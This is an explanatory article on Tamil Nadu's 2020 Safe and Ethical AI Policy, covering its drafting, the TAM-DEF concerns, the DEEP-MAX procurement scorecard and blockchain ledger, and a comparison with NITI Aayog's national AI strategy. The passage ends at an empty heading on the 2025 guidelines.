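# Tamil Nadu's Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020

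## How the policy was drafted, what it aims at and whom it binds

The *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* sets out how public bodies in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu should judge, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The state's Information Technology Department issued it on 18 September 2020 as the annex to a Government Order (G.O.), an executive order that binds officials but is not legislation. The Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency (TNeGA), a state body, wrote the text around six concerns about AI, abbreviated as TAM-DEF, and a seven-part scorecard, DEEP-MAX, which departments are to use to rate an AI system before the public has to deal with it. Other chapters aim to bring more AI into government and to help local researchers and start-ups build it.

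Tamil Nadu has more than 70 million inhabitants and a large software industry. TNeGA, an autonomous society under the Tamil Nadu Societies Registration Act of 1975, exists to put the state's administration online. Its chief executive is also the state's Commissioner of e-Governance. In February 2020 it offered services such as income and community certificates through 12,831 local centres, according to the *Policy Note 2020-2021* that the state's IT Department prepared for that year's budget.

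The agency that wrote the policy was also building the kind of systems it covers, though it had only recently moved into AI. In January 2019 the Chief Minister announced a Center of Excellence in Emerging Technologies (CEET) inside TNeGA. Later that year the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Policy Note 2019–2020* (2019) listed the centre's projects, which included finding internal bleeding in CT scans, spotting crop pests and taking attendance by computer vision. By early 2020, two government schools in Chennai and a management institute in Tiruchirappalli were trying out TNeGA's face-recognition system for attendance, and farmers could send a photograph of a damaged crop through a state app and get a diagnosis. TNeGA had also worked with Anna University on a chatbot, Anil, to guide people in Tamil through applications for certificates.

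### From announcement to launch

The policy began in the Legislative Assembly during the 2019–20 budget session, when the Minister for Information Technology moved Demand No. 31, the IT Department's request for funds, and announced that the state would release a "Policy for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence". The Government of Tamil Nadu mentions this announcement in the order without naming the minister, but the department's policy note for that budget bears the name of M. Manikandan.

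At the end of October 2019 officials expected to release the policy in eight to ten days, according to FXStreet's *Tamil Nadu government to develop state level policy for blockchain and AI* (2019), and Santosh Misra, TNeGA's chief executive, called it "perhaps the world's first policy" on the safe and ethical use of AI. Other coverage before the launch said three weeks. In Inc42's *Tamil Nadu’s AI Policy To Safeguard Citizens Will Be Out In 3 Weeks*, Misra described a "matrix" for telling correct uses of AI from incorrect ones, presumably the scorecard. Electronics For You's *Tamil Nadu Working on Safe and Ethical AI Policy* also reported plans for a rule book for agencies and vendors that handle private data. No separate rule book came with the order, and the closest equivalent is the policy's chapter of procurement guidelines.

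The eight to ten days turned into more than ten months. TNeGA had its main framework well before that period ended. The Government of Tamil Nadu's 2020–21 note, which has figures up to mid-March 2020, describes the agency as still working on the policy but already lists all six TAM-DEF concerns.

The order, G.O. (Ms) No. 24, cites only one earlier document, an email that TNeGA's chief executive sent on 8 September 2020. Hans Raj Verma, an Additional Chief Secretary, signed the order on 18 September. The next day, Chief Minister Edappadi K. Palaniswami announced the policy, along with blockchain and cybersecurity policies, by videoconference at an industry conference, Connect 2020 (DT Next, *TN announces policies for cybersecurity, blockchain, AI*, 2020). The official text of his address, the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Speech at CII Connect 2020* (2020), covers investment, broadband and a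 planned database of every family in the state, but does not mention the AI policy.

Little is recorded about consultation on the policy. The order refers only to "various Stakeholder Departments". Krishnan, in *Tamil Nadu to unveil a policy for ethical use of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that TNeGA had also consulted private software firms and citizen groups, but named none of them. Nothing in the order or the press coverage suggests that a draft was published for public comment. The Free Software Foundation Tamil Nadu (FSFTN), which had an obvious interest in the subject, discussed the document on 21 September, two days after its release, and FSFTN's *Comments on AI Policy 2020* (2020) refers to no earlier draft. This is weak evidence, since one group could have missed a draft, but it is consistent with the order and the press coverage.

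### Was it India's first state AI policy?

Several outlets reported the launch as a national first. Narasimhan (2020), in *Tamil Nadu becomes first state with AI, blockchain, cybersecurity policies*, applied the claim to all three policies, and the national portal IndiaAI repeated it. The state's own press release seems to have applied the words "first in the country" only to the blockchain policy, according to The News Minute's *Tamil Nadu CM EPS releases policy on blockchain, cybersecurity and AI*.

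The broad claim is wrong, because the Government of Telangana's *Telangana's AI Framework* (2020) came out in June 2020, three months before the Tamil Nadu order. In its foreword, the minister K. Taraka Rama Rao also lists cybersecurity and blockchain among the policies that Telangana, another southern state, had already released, so the other two firsts look doubtful as well. Telangana has made a rival claim, and Telangana Today's *TS excels in AI with actionable policy* (2021) describes the state as the first with an "actionable" AI policy framework.

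Tamil Nadu does seem to have started earlier. In October 2019 Misra was promising a policy within days, whereas Cellit's *Telangana to declare 2020 as the Year of AI* places Telangana's round table for drafting its framework on 18 December. Telangana's document is also mainly an industrial strategy, with a target of $5 billion a year in AI exports by 2025. On ethics, the Government of Telangana promised to set up a working committee and, after consulting it, adopt guidelines for government purchases of AI. Tamil Nadu put its purchasing guidelines and a scoring method into the policy itself. This supports a narrower claim, that Tamil Nadu was ahead of Telangana in giving departments a test to apply before an AI system goes live.

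### Why the drafters wanted special rules for AI

For their account of what makes AI hard to govern, the drafters went to a 2016 article by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems". The Government of Tamil Nadu takes four traits from it:

- **Discreetness.** Great numbers of coders, many of them anonymous, write and share code on sites such as GitHub, so it is almost impossible to pin responsibility for a given module on one person or organisation.
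- **Diffusiveness.** Algorithms spread across borders, and powerful ones often come out of short collaborations between people in different countries.
- **Discreteness.** People can design the components of one system in different places and at different times without conscious coordination, which makes the risks of the whole hard to analyse.
- **Opacity.** Companies keep the workings of their systems secret for competitive reasons, and some methods, deep learning among them, produce decisions that nobody can readily explain.

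The first three traits fit open-source code better than a finished product. A department that runs a tender knows who the vendor is and can refuse to buy. That may be why TNeGA put most of its safeguards at the point of purchase, although the drafters do not make this connection. Opacity, however, remains a problem in the products that government offices buy, which is why the policy requires suppliers to be able to explain how their systems reach decisions.

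The drafters' other argument, which draws on a 2019 journal article by Dwivedi, Misra and others, is that government has "twin but conflicting roles". As a user of AI it wants better services, less waste and a sensible allocation of resources, but as a regulator it has to keep the technology harmless. This description is fair, but the policy does little to separate the two roles. TNeGA builds AI systems, wrote the rules for them, helps departments score them, and is to design the blockchain ledger that will hold the scores. The order also puts TNeGA in charge of implementing and monitoring the policy, in consultation with the IT Department.

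### Goals, objectives and scope

The Government of Tamil Nadu lists six goals and six objectives, which overlap considerably. Two of the goals concern government use: faster and more secure public services, and better internal workflows. One goal and two objectives are safeguards. They cover AI that is inclusive, fair and free of bias, a framework for its safe and ethical use in government, and guidelines for evaluating a system before it reaches the public. The remaining seven items promote AI.

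The promotional chapters are also among the most detailed. Departments are to identify datasets for release, and a task force under TNeGA's chief executive would set the standards for sharing them. The state would set up a research centre on AI for governance with companies and universities. It would also open its administrative problems to students and start-ups and share the intellectual property in the results with them. The objectives include a "regulatory sandbox", which usually means that a regulator relaxes some rules for a trial, but the later chapter describes only a place where start-ups can get computing power and data that they could not otherwise afford. Training would extend to all three branches of government, with workshops and live demonstrations for senior officers, short courses and foreign exchanges for legislators, and a programme for judicial officers that the government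 would draw up in consultation with the High Court.

The scope clause covers three groups of bodies:

1. authorities that exist under a central or state law and that the Government of Tamil Nadu owns or controls, or that receive any aid from it, directly or indirectly;
2. cooperatives, trusts, societies, public sector undertakings and boards whose administration the state controls or whose officers it appoints;
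3. the state's partnerships and joint venture companies.

The phrase about indirect aid is broad, and on a plain reading it might cover a private college partly funded by state grants. The clause does not exempt the police. It does exclude private firms acting on their own account, and the policy covers a company only when it supplies a body on the list. One of the policy's examples of harm is a credit-scoring system that unfairly denies loans to a particular group, yet a private bank running such a system would have no obligations under the policy.

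The policy is less clear about what counts as AI. It gives a general description and lists six "key characteristics", among them learning from experience, image recognition and rule-based reasoning, but does not specify whether a system needs all six or just one. If one is enough, an old-fashioned program that applies fixed eligibility rules to a pension claim would also need a scorecard.

### How far the text binds

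A Government Order is an instruction down the chain of command. Verma signed this one "By Order of the Governor", the formula for executive acts of an Indian state, and sent it to every department, head of department and district collector, who must follow it as they would any other order. The IT Department can revise the policy without going back to the Assembly. The order cites no Act, although Tamil Nadu had earlier given digital government rules a firmer legal basis. The state formally notified its 2016 rules on electronic service delivery, which rest on sections 6 and 6A of the national Information Technology Act, as the Government of Tamil Nadu records in the 2019–20 note.

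Even as an instruction, the text wavers. The Government of Tamil Nadu often puts the same step in the language of duty in one place and in the language of invitation in another:

| Step | Wording that binds | Wording that invites |
|---|---|---|
| Using the framework and scorecard | The state "will use" them for all AI systems before public roll-out (section 6) | The policy "recommends" them (order and executive summary) |
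| Consulting CEET before buying | Agencies "would have to follow" the procurement guidelines (section 8) | Departments "are requested to consult" CEET (the first of those guidelines) |
| Renewing a system's scores | Periodic updates "are to be ensured" (section 7) | Departments "are encouraged" to update, with six months as a suggested maximum interval (section 8) |
| Recording scores on the ledger | Scores "have to be stored" there (section 7) | Departments "are encouraged to use it" (section 8) |

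An official who bought a system without consulting CEET could reasonably defend the purchase by pointing to the word "requested". The strongest sentence is in section 9, which says departments and the other listed bodies "are expected to strictly adhere" to the guidelines "discussed in Sec 7". But the procurement guidelines are in section 8, and section 7 describes the scorecard. Sections 8 and 9 also refer to the bodies listed in "section 4", when the list is in section 5. Each reference is one number too low, which suggests that somebody added or renumbered a chapter late and did not correct the text. Readers are unlikely to mistake which bodies the drafters meant. The error over section 7 matters more because that section has firmer wording on scores and the ledger, and it is unclear which section's wording departments must strictly follow.

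Section 9 also creates the policy's one oversight body, a Safe & Ethical AI Monitoring Committee. The Chief Secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, is to head it. Its members are secretaries and senior officers from selected departments, including the law department, and experts in AI or policy from leading academic and research institutions. The policy reserves no seat for citizens' groups. On paper, the committee is the only check not handled by TNeGA or its parent department. The policy does not specify how many outside experts the committee needs, how often it meets, whether it publishes anything or what it can do about a department that ignores the guidelines.

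The policy contains no penalties. The government may reject or recall an AI application that fails its criteria, but any discipline for the official who bought it would have to come from ordinary service rules. The policy sets no date for the committee's first meeting or for the ledger, which has to wait for the state's general blockchain platform. It also sets no deadline for scoring the systems already in use, such as the attendance cameras in the two Chennai schools. It calls for an audit trail that agencies can produce when someone challenges a decision or goes to court, but it names no office to receive complaints and gives the person affected no right to a human review. The part on citizens covers school and college curricula, skills training and awareness sessions.

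## The TAM-DEF framework and the DEEP-MAX scorecard

The policy's demands on a department depend largely on two tools, the TAM-DEF list of concerns and the DEEP-MAX scorecard. Both came from TNeGA's chief executive, Santosh Misra, who had set them out a year earlier in a signed section of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by Dwivedi, Hughes and colleagues (2019), a journal article that grew out of a workshop at Swansea University. Each expert was asked for three or four pages, and the contributions were printed "in largely unedited form".

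Misra compared lists of AI concerns from Intel, the Japanese trade ministry, NITI Aayog and others, found that they differed widely, and argued that officials needed one list short enough to use. The section does not explain the choice of these six concerns. TAM-DEF has no heading for jobs, which several of the lists include, or for accuracy and reliability, which a British draft standard includes.

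Misra proposed this while a serving official and reported no trial of it. The section has no example of a scored system and no check on whether two assessors would give the same system the same score. Later publications do not report any of these either. *Public Policy and Regulatory Challenges of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Misra, Das and colleagues (2020), aims to explore the difficulties of using AI in government rather than to test a tool. *Public Policy Challenges to AI-Driven GovTech Solutions in India*, a book chapter by Misra and Gupta from after the release of GPT-4, describes the scorecard again and mentions Tamil Nadu's cataract-screening, crop-pest and attendance systems, but gives no score for any of them.

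*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a blog article on the website of the Government of India's National e-Governance Division, describes the scoring as operational but gives no scores either. The order it cites assigned the state's AI Mission to TNeGA (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2024). More generally, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

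### The six concerns

The policy's account of the six concerns comes largely from Misra's section, often word for word. Most of the changes soften Misra's text.

Transparency and audit are meant to keep a system from remaining a black box to the people who deal with it. In 2019 Misra wrote that suppliers "must explain" how a system decides, whereas the Government of Tamil Nadu wrote that they "should be capable of explaining" it. Misra and Gupta later asked only that a system identify the "broad contours" of its decision-making. That may be the most that can realistically be asked of deep learning, but it would not tell a pensioner why her payment stopped. The policy also calls for an audit trail of individual decisions, which would probably help her more.

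The accountability and legal issues component covers who is responsible for a mistake. According to the policy, the law divides liability for an ordinary machine among its operator, owner and manufacturer. When a machine makes its own decisions, perhaps in ways its designer never intended, the policy calls the question of liability "very hard to answer" and does not try to answer it. It has no rule on who compensates a citizen for a wrong decision and no model clause for contracts. The difficulty seems smaller than the policy suggests, at least for the bodies it covers. If a department stops a pension on a program's advice, the department has still taken that action, and the pensioner knows whom to complain about.

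Misuse protection means preventing people from using a system for unintended purposes. The Government of Tamil Nadu wants to minimise misuse without "excessive regulation", but gives no further instruction under this heading. In the original version, Misra called misuse the toughest of the six problems and warned that dictatorial governments could use AI to suppress freedom, but the policy's drafters left out that warning.

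The fourth concern, digital divide and data deficit, is that AI will help communities least when there is little good data about them. These communities are often poor and never had the money to collect it. If people cannot get online, their views may also be missed. Misra treated this concern separately from fairness because, according to figures available in 2019, more than half of the world's population had no internet access. The policy sets no specific duty for this concern, although one of the seven scores covers it.

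Ethics has two parts. The first is privacy and data protection, since AI systems are likely to store and share very detailed personal data and must keep it safe. The second is "human and environmental values". A system must conform to values such as respect, dignity, kindness and compassion, and it should be clear whether it has to give preference to children, the elderly, pregnant women, the sick or the vulnerable. Misra had assumed that it does, and had also given an environmental example, a system that maximises mineral output and ignores the pollution it causes. The policy keeps "environmental" in the heading, but the text under it doesn't mention the environment.

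The policy's strictest wording is in its section on fairness and equity, which warns that AI could expose people with little bargaining power to exploitation. Systems "shall not exhibit any gender or racial bias" and must avoid "social profiling", especially in law enforcement, fraud detection and crime prevention. The policy does not define social profiling, but Misra's section gives examples of what it might mean, such as excluding people from financial institutions because of their postcode or charging them more for insurance because of a personal characteristic. A strict reading would complicate fraud detection, which generally works by finding features that fraudulent claims have in common. If one of those features is a neighbourhood, the policy gives officials no guidance on whether they may use it.

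### Seven scores for six concerns

DEEP-MAX turns these concerns into questions about a particular product. The questions below are based on the Government of Tamil Nadu's, and the last column is based on Misra's account of how TAM-DEF and DEEP-MAX fit together.

| DEEP-MAX parameter | Question for the assessor | TAM-DEF concern |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | How well does the system's training cover race, gender, religion, language, colour, features, food habits, accent and so on? | Fairness and equity |
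| Equity and fairness | Does it promote equity and treat everyone fairly? | Fairness and equity |
| Ethics | How well does it preserve dignity, fairness, respect, compassion and kindness? | Ethics (human values) |
| Privacy and data protection | How well does it protect privacy, and does it have data protection built in? | Ethics (privacy) |
| Misuse protection | Do its features inhibit or discourage misuse? | Misuse protection |
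| Audit and transparency | How good is the auditability of its decisions? | Transparency and audit |
| Cross-geography and society | How well does it work in different places and societies, especially disadvantaged ones? | Digital divide and data deficit |
| No parameter | None | Accountability and legal issues |

Misra split fairness and ethics in two so that diversity and privacy, which Misra thought critical, would each have a visible score. Fairness still appears in both the equity and ethics questions, so one assessor might deduct one point for an unfair system while another deducts two for the same fault. The diversity question does not mention caste, an obvious ground of discrimination in India, although its "etc." leaves room for it. Accuracy has no score of its own and is assessed only through the question about different places and societies.

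Misra and Gupta give two reasons for leaving out accountability and law: legal questions are hard to treat mathematically, and laws differ between countries. The second reason made sense for the worldwide rating scheme that Misra proposed in 2019, but it is weak for a single state buying under its own law. The first is also doubtful while the scores are only 0 or 1. Whether a contract names who is liable for a wrong decision is a yes-or-no question, and it is easier to answer than whether a program preserves kindness. Departments are still supposed to consider accountability, because the buying guidelines call for an evaluation against all the concerns as well as a satisfactory score. But a system could score seven out of seven with nobody clearly liable for its errors.

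### How a department is supposed to buy

The guidelines of the Government of Tamil Nadu amount to six steps:

1. The department consults CEET before it buys, and TNeGA helps it analyse the product.
2. It evaluates the system against the concerns and gives it a 1 for each DEEP-MAX parameter that it meets and a 0 for each that it does not.
3. It may ignore any parameter that is "inconsequential" for the intended use.
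4. It records the scores on the ACTS-Blockchain or, until that exists, in whatever other store TNeGA devises.
5. It scores the system again at regular intervals, of six months at most.
6. The government, or an agency acting for it, sets acceptability criteria for the use in question and can reject or recall a system that fails them.

The criteria come last on the list, but a department needs them at the second step, where it must make sure the score is "satisfactory". A department could abuse the third step by dropping a parameter that its preferred product would fail, and it does not have to give a written reason.

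The policy justifies regular rescoring by saying that AI systems "tend to be self-learning" and might turn "rogue". Many products, however, do not learn after installation and change when the supplier updates them. An update could come the day after a scoring, so requiring a new score after every update would catch more of these changes. Regular rescoring is still useful for a system that never changes, because the conditions it is used in may change, for example when a pest arrives that the app was not trained to recognise.

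Scoring each parameter 0 or 1 was meant as a start. TNeGA "would endeavor" to produce a scale from 0 to 10 for each parameter, and would seek help from universities, volunteers, standards bodies, other governments and non-profits in designing the test data. Designing these data is a bigger job than the policy suggests. In Dwivedi and colleagues, Misra pointed out that different classes of AI need different test data, and listed seven areas of application, from computer vision to financial decisions. Seven parameters across seven areas would require up to 49 test sets. Misra and Gupta still recommend the binary score until standard test data become available.

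Some of the parameters also can't be measured well with test data. Tamil Nadu's policy takes each of the seven scores from a standardised dataset, but no dataset will show whether a school restricts who can look at its camera records, so somebody has to go and check. Singapore's AI Verify scheme allows for this. It assesses its 11 principles by technical tests, process checks or both, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*.

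### Scoring a pest app and an attendance system

TNeGA's crop-pest app and its face-recognition system for school attendance can serve as examples. All of the error rates below are invented.

Diversity is left out of the pest app's score because the drafters call it "probably not relevant" for pest identification. That is reasonable for photographs, but language and accent would matter if the app also took spoken questions. The app should score 1 on privacy fairly easily if it keeps little beyond the picture and protects the farmer's details.

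Cross-geography is harder to score because assessors may apply different standards. Suppose the app names the right pest in 90% of photographs from the river delta, where most of its training pictures come from, and in 75% of those from the hills. It would get a 1 from an assessor who wants at least 70% everywhere, but a 0 from one who wants a gap of no more than ten percentage points.

For the attendance system, no parameter is safe to ignore. Take a school of 1,000 pupils, all present. The system fails to recognise 2% of the 800 pupils who resemble the faces in its training data, and 5% of the 200 who do not. It therefore marks 26 children absent by mistake, 16 from the larger group and 10 from the smaller, for an overall error rate of 2.6%. Over a school year of 200 days, a pupil in the larger group would lose about 4 days of attendance on average and a pupil in the smaller group about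 10. The diversity score depends on the rule:

| Rule for scoring a 1 | Invented result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error of 3% or less | 2.6% | 1 |
| Error of 3% or less in every group | 5% in the smaller group | 0 |
| Gap of 5 points or less between groups | 3 points | 1 |
| No group with more than twice the error of another | 2.5 times | 0 |

An assessor could defend any of these rules, and the policy does not choose between them. A binary score also fails to show partial improvement. If the supplier cut the error in the smaller group from 5% to 3.1%, the system would still get a 0 under the second rule. A 0–10 scale would show the improvement, but the department would still need to set a minimum score for buying a system.

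The same gap exists for the total score. The policy doesn't make any one parameter compulsory, so a department could accept an attendance system that scored six out of seven and lost its point on privacy. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has an AI readiness tool with a stated pass mark of 60%, and an organisation that scores lower has to address its weaknesses before going further. The tool rates an organisation's preparedness rather than a product, and the 60% figure is probably somewhat arbitrary, but everyone involved knows it before scoring starts.

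### What the blockchain would hold

A blockchain is a ledger that several computers keep in common. Each new batch of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the batch before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain and other holders of the ledger can tell. TNeGA was to build the ACTS-Blockchain on top of the state's general blockchain platform, Nambikai Inayam, and open it to public view. The Government of Tamil Nadu gives it three uses:

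- It would hold certificates for training data, so that a buyer could check whether the developers had used data that was diverse in gender, language, religion and so on.
- It would hold the DEEP-MAX scores, which would travel with each AI module along with its data certificate.
- It would log changes to sensitive databases. If someone added a face to a police system for recognising dangerous criminals, the ledger would show the change and who authorised it.

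Under Misra's 2019 design, the ledger would also have carried an "activation atlas", a visual map of the features that a neural network responds to, to help explain the network's decisions and poor scores. The state dropped this fourth use.

The log would make misuse traceable, which is weaker than the "built-in misuse prevention" that the policy promises. An official authorised to add faces could add the wrong ones, and the ledger would record the change as properly authorised. It is also unclear how a publicly viewable ledger would handle entries about a police database, because the policy does not discuss which details the public would see.

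### The Free Software Foundation's objections

FSFTN questioned the scoring method, asking how anyone would know the test data were correct, what threshold would determine whether an algorithm took proper account of social discrimination, and whether people or other algorithms would judge this. It also objected to the electricity a blockchain might use.

The policy partly answers the first three. TNeGA promised to design the test data sets with outside partners, which would be a good answer if the sets existed. The government can set acceptability criteria for each use, but the policy itself gives no pass mark and doesn't say what earns a 1 on a single parameter. At the binary stage, the judges are people from the buying department, helped by TNeGA. These officials would be assessing a product that their own department wants to buy and that, in some cases, TNeGA built.

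The energy objection is weaker. FSFTN had in mind proof-of-work, the method behind Bitcoin, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle for the right to add the next batch of entries. This competition uses a great deal of power and is useful mainly where strangers who don't trust each other can join the network. A ledger run by a few known government offices does not need it. The offices can approve new entries by digital signature, which uses an amount of energy closer to that of an ordinary shared database. The policy could have settled the matter by specifying which method Nambikai Inayam would use, but it does not.

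FSFTN's better question was whether the drafters had considered any other tamper-proof way of storing the scores. If TNeGA controlled every computer on the network, it could rewrite the whole ledger. A signed list of scores on a public website, which newspapers and citizens' groups could copy, would give much the same protection for less work.

Protecting a score against tampering does not make it correct, whatever the technology. Once a training dataset's certificate is on the ledger, buyers could verify only that someone issued it and that nobody has altered it since, although the Government of Tamil Nadu expects that they could "easily" verify the dataset's diversity. The ledger would usefully stop a department from quietly changing a score after a complaint. But if the assessor of the invented attendance system chose the first rule and entered a 1 for diversity, the ledger would preserve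 that 1, and the 200 pupils in the smaller group would go on losing ten days a year.

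## How it compares with NITI Aayog's national strategy

NITI Aayog, the Government of India's policy think tank, published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018. It was the main national document on AI when Tamil Nadu issued its policy. Comparing the two texts can show what each government emphasised and how it designed its measures, but not whether either text changed what departments do.

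### The 2018 strategy

The finance minister asked for a national AI programme in the 2018–19 budget speech, and NITI Aayog responded with a discussion paper of more than 100 pages under the slogan "AI for All". NITI Aayog wanted India to lead in AI that meets social needs, then export what works to other developing countries. It chose health, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport, five sectors where it expected private firms to do too little without government help.

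The national strategy proposed two kinds of research centre. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research and receive 500 million to 1 billion rupees each. Industry would lead the International Centres for Transformational AI, which would turn the results into products. Each of these would receive 2 to 5 billion rupees for the first five years from public and private sources. The strategy also proposed a shared cloud computing platform for researchers and a national marketplace for data, data labelling and finished models. Apart from these figures, NITI Aayog deliberately left execution and finance open until it had consulted more widely.

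In a chapter of about five pages on ethics, privacy and security, NITI Aayog rejected the view, common among developers, that decisions based on data are neutral. Old data can carry old prejudices, so its interim remedy was to look for biases in each application, assess their effect and reduce them. It wanted explanations rather than the publication of code, and warned that too much disclosure could let people game a system. Tamil Nadu's policy does not discuss this problem, which matters for a welfare office because dishonest applicants who know which answers trigger a fraud check will avoid them.

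On privacy, NITI Aayog backed sector-specific rules and the data protection law that a committee under Justice Srikrishna was then working on. The strategy's section on security is mostly about liability. It suggested a negligence test instead of strict liability, "safe harbours" for developers who had taken proper steps to design, test and monitor a product, damages in proportion to each party's responsibility, and no lawsuits over harm that has not happened. These rules favour developers, but they attempt to settle the question of liability, which Tamil Nadu's policy leaves open.

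In its *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, the research group Centre for Internet and Society (CIS India) criticised the strategy for leaving out defence and for ignoring how AI could help disabled people, although an earlier task force had included this among its ten areas.

| | National strategy, 2018 | Tamil Nadu policy, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Indian leadership in AI for social needs | Safe and ethical AI in government, and more of it |
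| Audience | Ministries, universities, companies | State departments and bodies the state controls or aids |
| Ethical content | Fairness, transparency, privacy, security | The six TAM-DEF concerns |
| Tools | Research grants, shared computing, a data marketplace | DEEP-MAX, purchasing guidelines, a ledger of scores |
| Institutions | Research centres, with an ethics council at each | TNeGA, CEET and a monitoring committee |
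| Money | Proposed sums for each centre | No sum |
| Force | Discussion paper | Executive order |

NITI Aayog's national paper is a development strategy with an ethics chapter. It lists about 30 recommendations for the government, and only five come under responsible AI. These cover research ethics, privacy law, privacy research, guidelines for particular sectors and a centre for studying the sustainability of AI technologies. None gives officials a way to judge a product before buying it.

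It fits Tamil Nadu's policy less well. That policy is closer to a small development strategy that includes a purchasing procedure. Only three of its 12 goals and objectives are safeguards, the purchasing guidelines fill only two pages, and their wording is often too soft for a rulebook. However, the chapters on the six concerns, the scorecard, purchasing and oversight run to 16 pages, against eight for training and promotion.

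### Traces of the strategy in the state's text

The policy's list of six references omits the 2018 strategy, though Misra certainly knew of it. In 2019, Misra compared lists of concerns, including NITI Aayog's, and *Public Policy and Regulatory Challenges of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Misra's 2020 conference paper with three co-authors, cites the strategy.

The policy's wording is better evidence that it drew on the strategy. The Government of Tamil Nadu wants its research centre to develop "a better understanding of existing core research problems" and to push technology frontiers "through the creation of new knowledge". NITI Aayog had described its COREs in almost the same words. The two definitions of AI also list perceiving, learning, problem solving and decision making in the same order. The drafters probably worked from the strategy without crediting it, though they may have found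 these phrases in a third document.

The policy overlaps with NITI Aayog's strategy in its introductory and promotional chapters. Its ethical chapters follow Misra's 2019 text, and their wording does not resemble that of NITI Aayog's ethics chapter.

### Six concerns and seven principles

NITI Aayog returned to ethics with its *Working Document* (2020), a draft for an expert consultation on 21 July 2020, and took comments until 20 August. CIS India called the draft a "significant statement of intent" and wanted an actionable framework to follow. The final version, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), came out in February 2021 as Part 1 of a series and kept the draft's seven principles. The Tamil Nadu order therefore came two months after the draft principles were circulated and five months before the final paper.

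Misra published TAM-DEF in 2019, before NITI Aayog's draft, so it cannot have come from the draft. There is also no sign that TAM-DEF influenced the draft, which does not mention Tamil Nadu. NITI Aayog based its principles on case studies, the Constitution and international standards. In the final paper, NITI Aayog wrote that India had no overarching guidance framework for AI. That was true at the national level, but the paper's survey of existing guidance also left out Tamil Nadu's policy.

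| TAM-DEF concern | Closest principle in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|
| Transparency and audit | Transparency |
| Accountability and legal issues | Accountability |
| Misuse protection | Privacy and security (in part) |
| Digital divide and data deficit | Inclusivity and non-discrimination (in part) |
| Ethics | Privacy and security; positive human values |
| Fairness and equity | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination |
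| None | Safety and reliability |

The largest gap in the state's list is that it has no heading for safety and reliability. Under this principle, NITI Aayog wants a system to work as intended throughout its life, with ways to complain and obtain compensation if it causes harm. One of its examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the background of the photographs. A crop-pest app could fail in the same way if most of its training pictures of one pest came from fields with red soil. The cross-geography score might reveal this problem, but only if the assessor tested the app on other soils.

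NITI Aayog's non-discrimination principle also lists caste, unlike Tamil Nadu's diversity question. Neither lists disability, which CIS India had criticised the 2018 strategy for omitting.

Tamil Nadu's list is stronger on misuse and missing data. NITI Aayog discusses malicious use, with the Cambridge Analytica scandal as its main case, but has no separate principle for it. NITI Aayog's inclusivity principle protects people from being unfairly excluded from a service, but it does not directly cover a community that gets a poor service because nobody has collected enough data about it.

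### The Constitution and "democratic values"

NITI Aayog drew its principles from the Constitution. It cited equality before the law (Article 14), the ban on discrimination (Articles 15 and 16), the right to life (Article 21), which courts have read to include privacy and healthcare, and the state's duty to reduce inequality (Article 38). It also relied on the Supreme Court's doctrine of constitutional morality, which protects the rights of minorities against the moral views of the majority.

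The Government of Tamil Nadu instead wrote that its framework would keep evaluation "aligned to democratic values", but did not define the phrase. The policy warns that a badly designed system could interfere with the right to life or freedom, but it never cites the Constitution.

The legal difference is small, because the Constitution binds Tamil Nadu's departments whatever the policy says, and NITI Aayog's principles are not law. But the constitutional version is more useful to an assessor because it comes with a list of prohibited grounds of discrimination and a body of court decisions. Article 15 also permits special provision for disadvantaged groups, so an assessor would know that applying a lawful quota for Scheduled Castes does not by itself make a system unlawfully biased. The phrase "democratic values" does not help with that case, and an official could take it to mean whatever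 most people want.

### What the 2021 papers offered a buyer

An appendix to the February paper is a self-assessment guide for anyone who designs, buys or runs an AI system. NITI Aayog advises buyers to write their fairness goals and the vendor's responsibilities into the procurement document. It also recommends a complaints channel (ideally free), terms that let outsiders audit the system, and a record of error rates for different groups. With the invented attendance system, the department would have to choose its rule on errors before suppliers bid, so it could not pick one later to suit a favoured product. The guide does not recommend a particular rule, and it has no score or pass mark.

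The same paper describes how the National Health Authority, which is responsible for a public health insurance scheme, bought software to flag fraudulent claims. In its tender, the Authority reserved 8% of the evaluation for a bidder's ability to learn from feedback, reduce false positives and handle errors, and it linked part of the payment to the proportion of true positives. It also set a minimum for the number and value of frauds detected, so that a supplier could not do well by flagging almost nothing. Patients get treatment even if the software flags the claim. These terms cover much less than DEEP-MAX does, but a supplier that falls short on them loses marks or payment.

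NITI Aayog took comments on a separate draft about enforcement, also called *Working Document*, until 15 January 2021. Part 2 of the series followed in August. *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) recommended regulation in proportion to risk, with light treatment for low-risk systems and more scrutiny for those that could violate fundamental rights. DEEP-MAX has no risk levels, so a pest app and a police face-recognition system are assessed on the same seven questions, except for any that the department drops as inconsequential.

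On procurement, Satish and Syal wanted "specific indicators, their measurement techniques, tools and sandboxes" for judging whether a system is trustworthy, but they did not supply the indicators. They also wanted model tender documents, terms on liability and, for some projects, a committee of experts. They warned against adding so many layers of approval that purchases stall.

In Part 2, Satish and Syal name Tamil Nadu and Telangana as states that have policies for responsible AI. They cite Tamil Nadu's policy in a footnote and say it has a framework for evaluating systems before roll-out. They suggest that a proposed national Council for Ethics and Technology could learn from the states while keeping their policies consistent. NITI Aayog therefore knew of Tamil Nadu's policy by August 2021, but there is no evidence that the policy shaped its recommendations. The policy is mentioned in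 a paragraph on coordination with the states, but not in the paragraphs on procurement, where its seven-part scorecard would have been an obvious example.

### The 2025 guidelines

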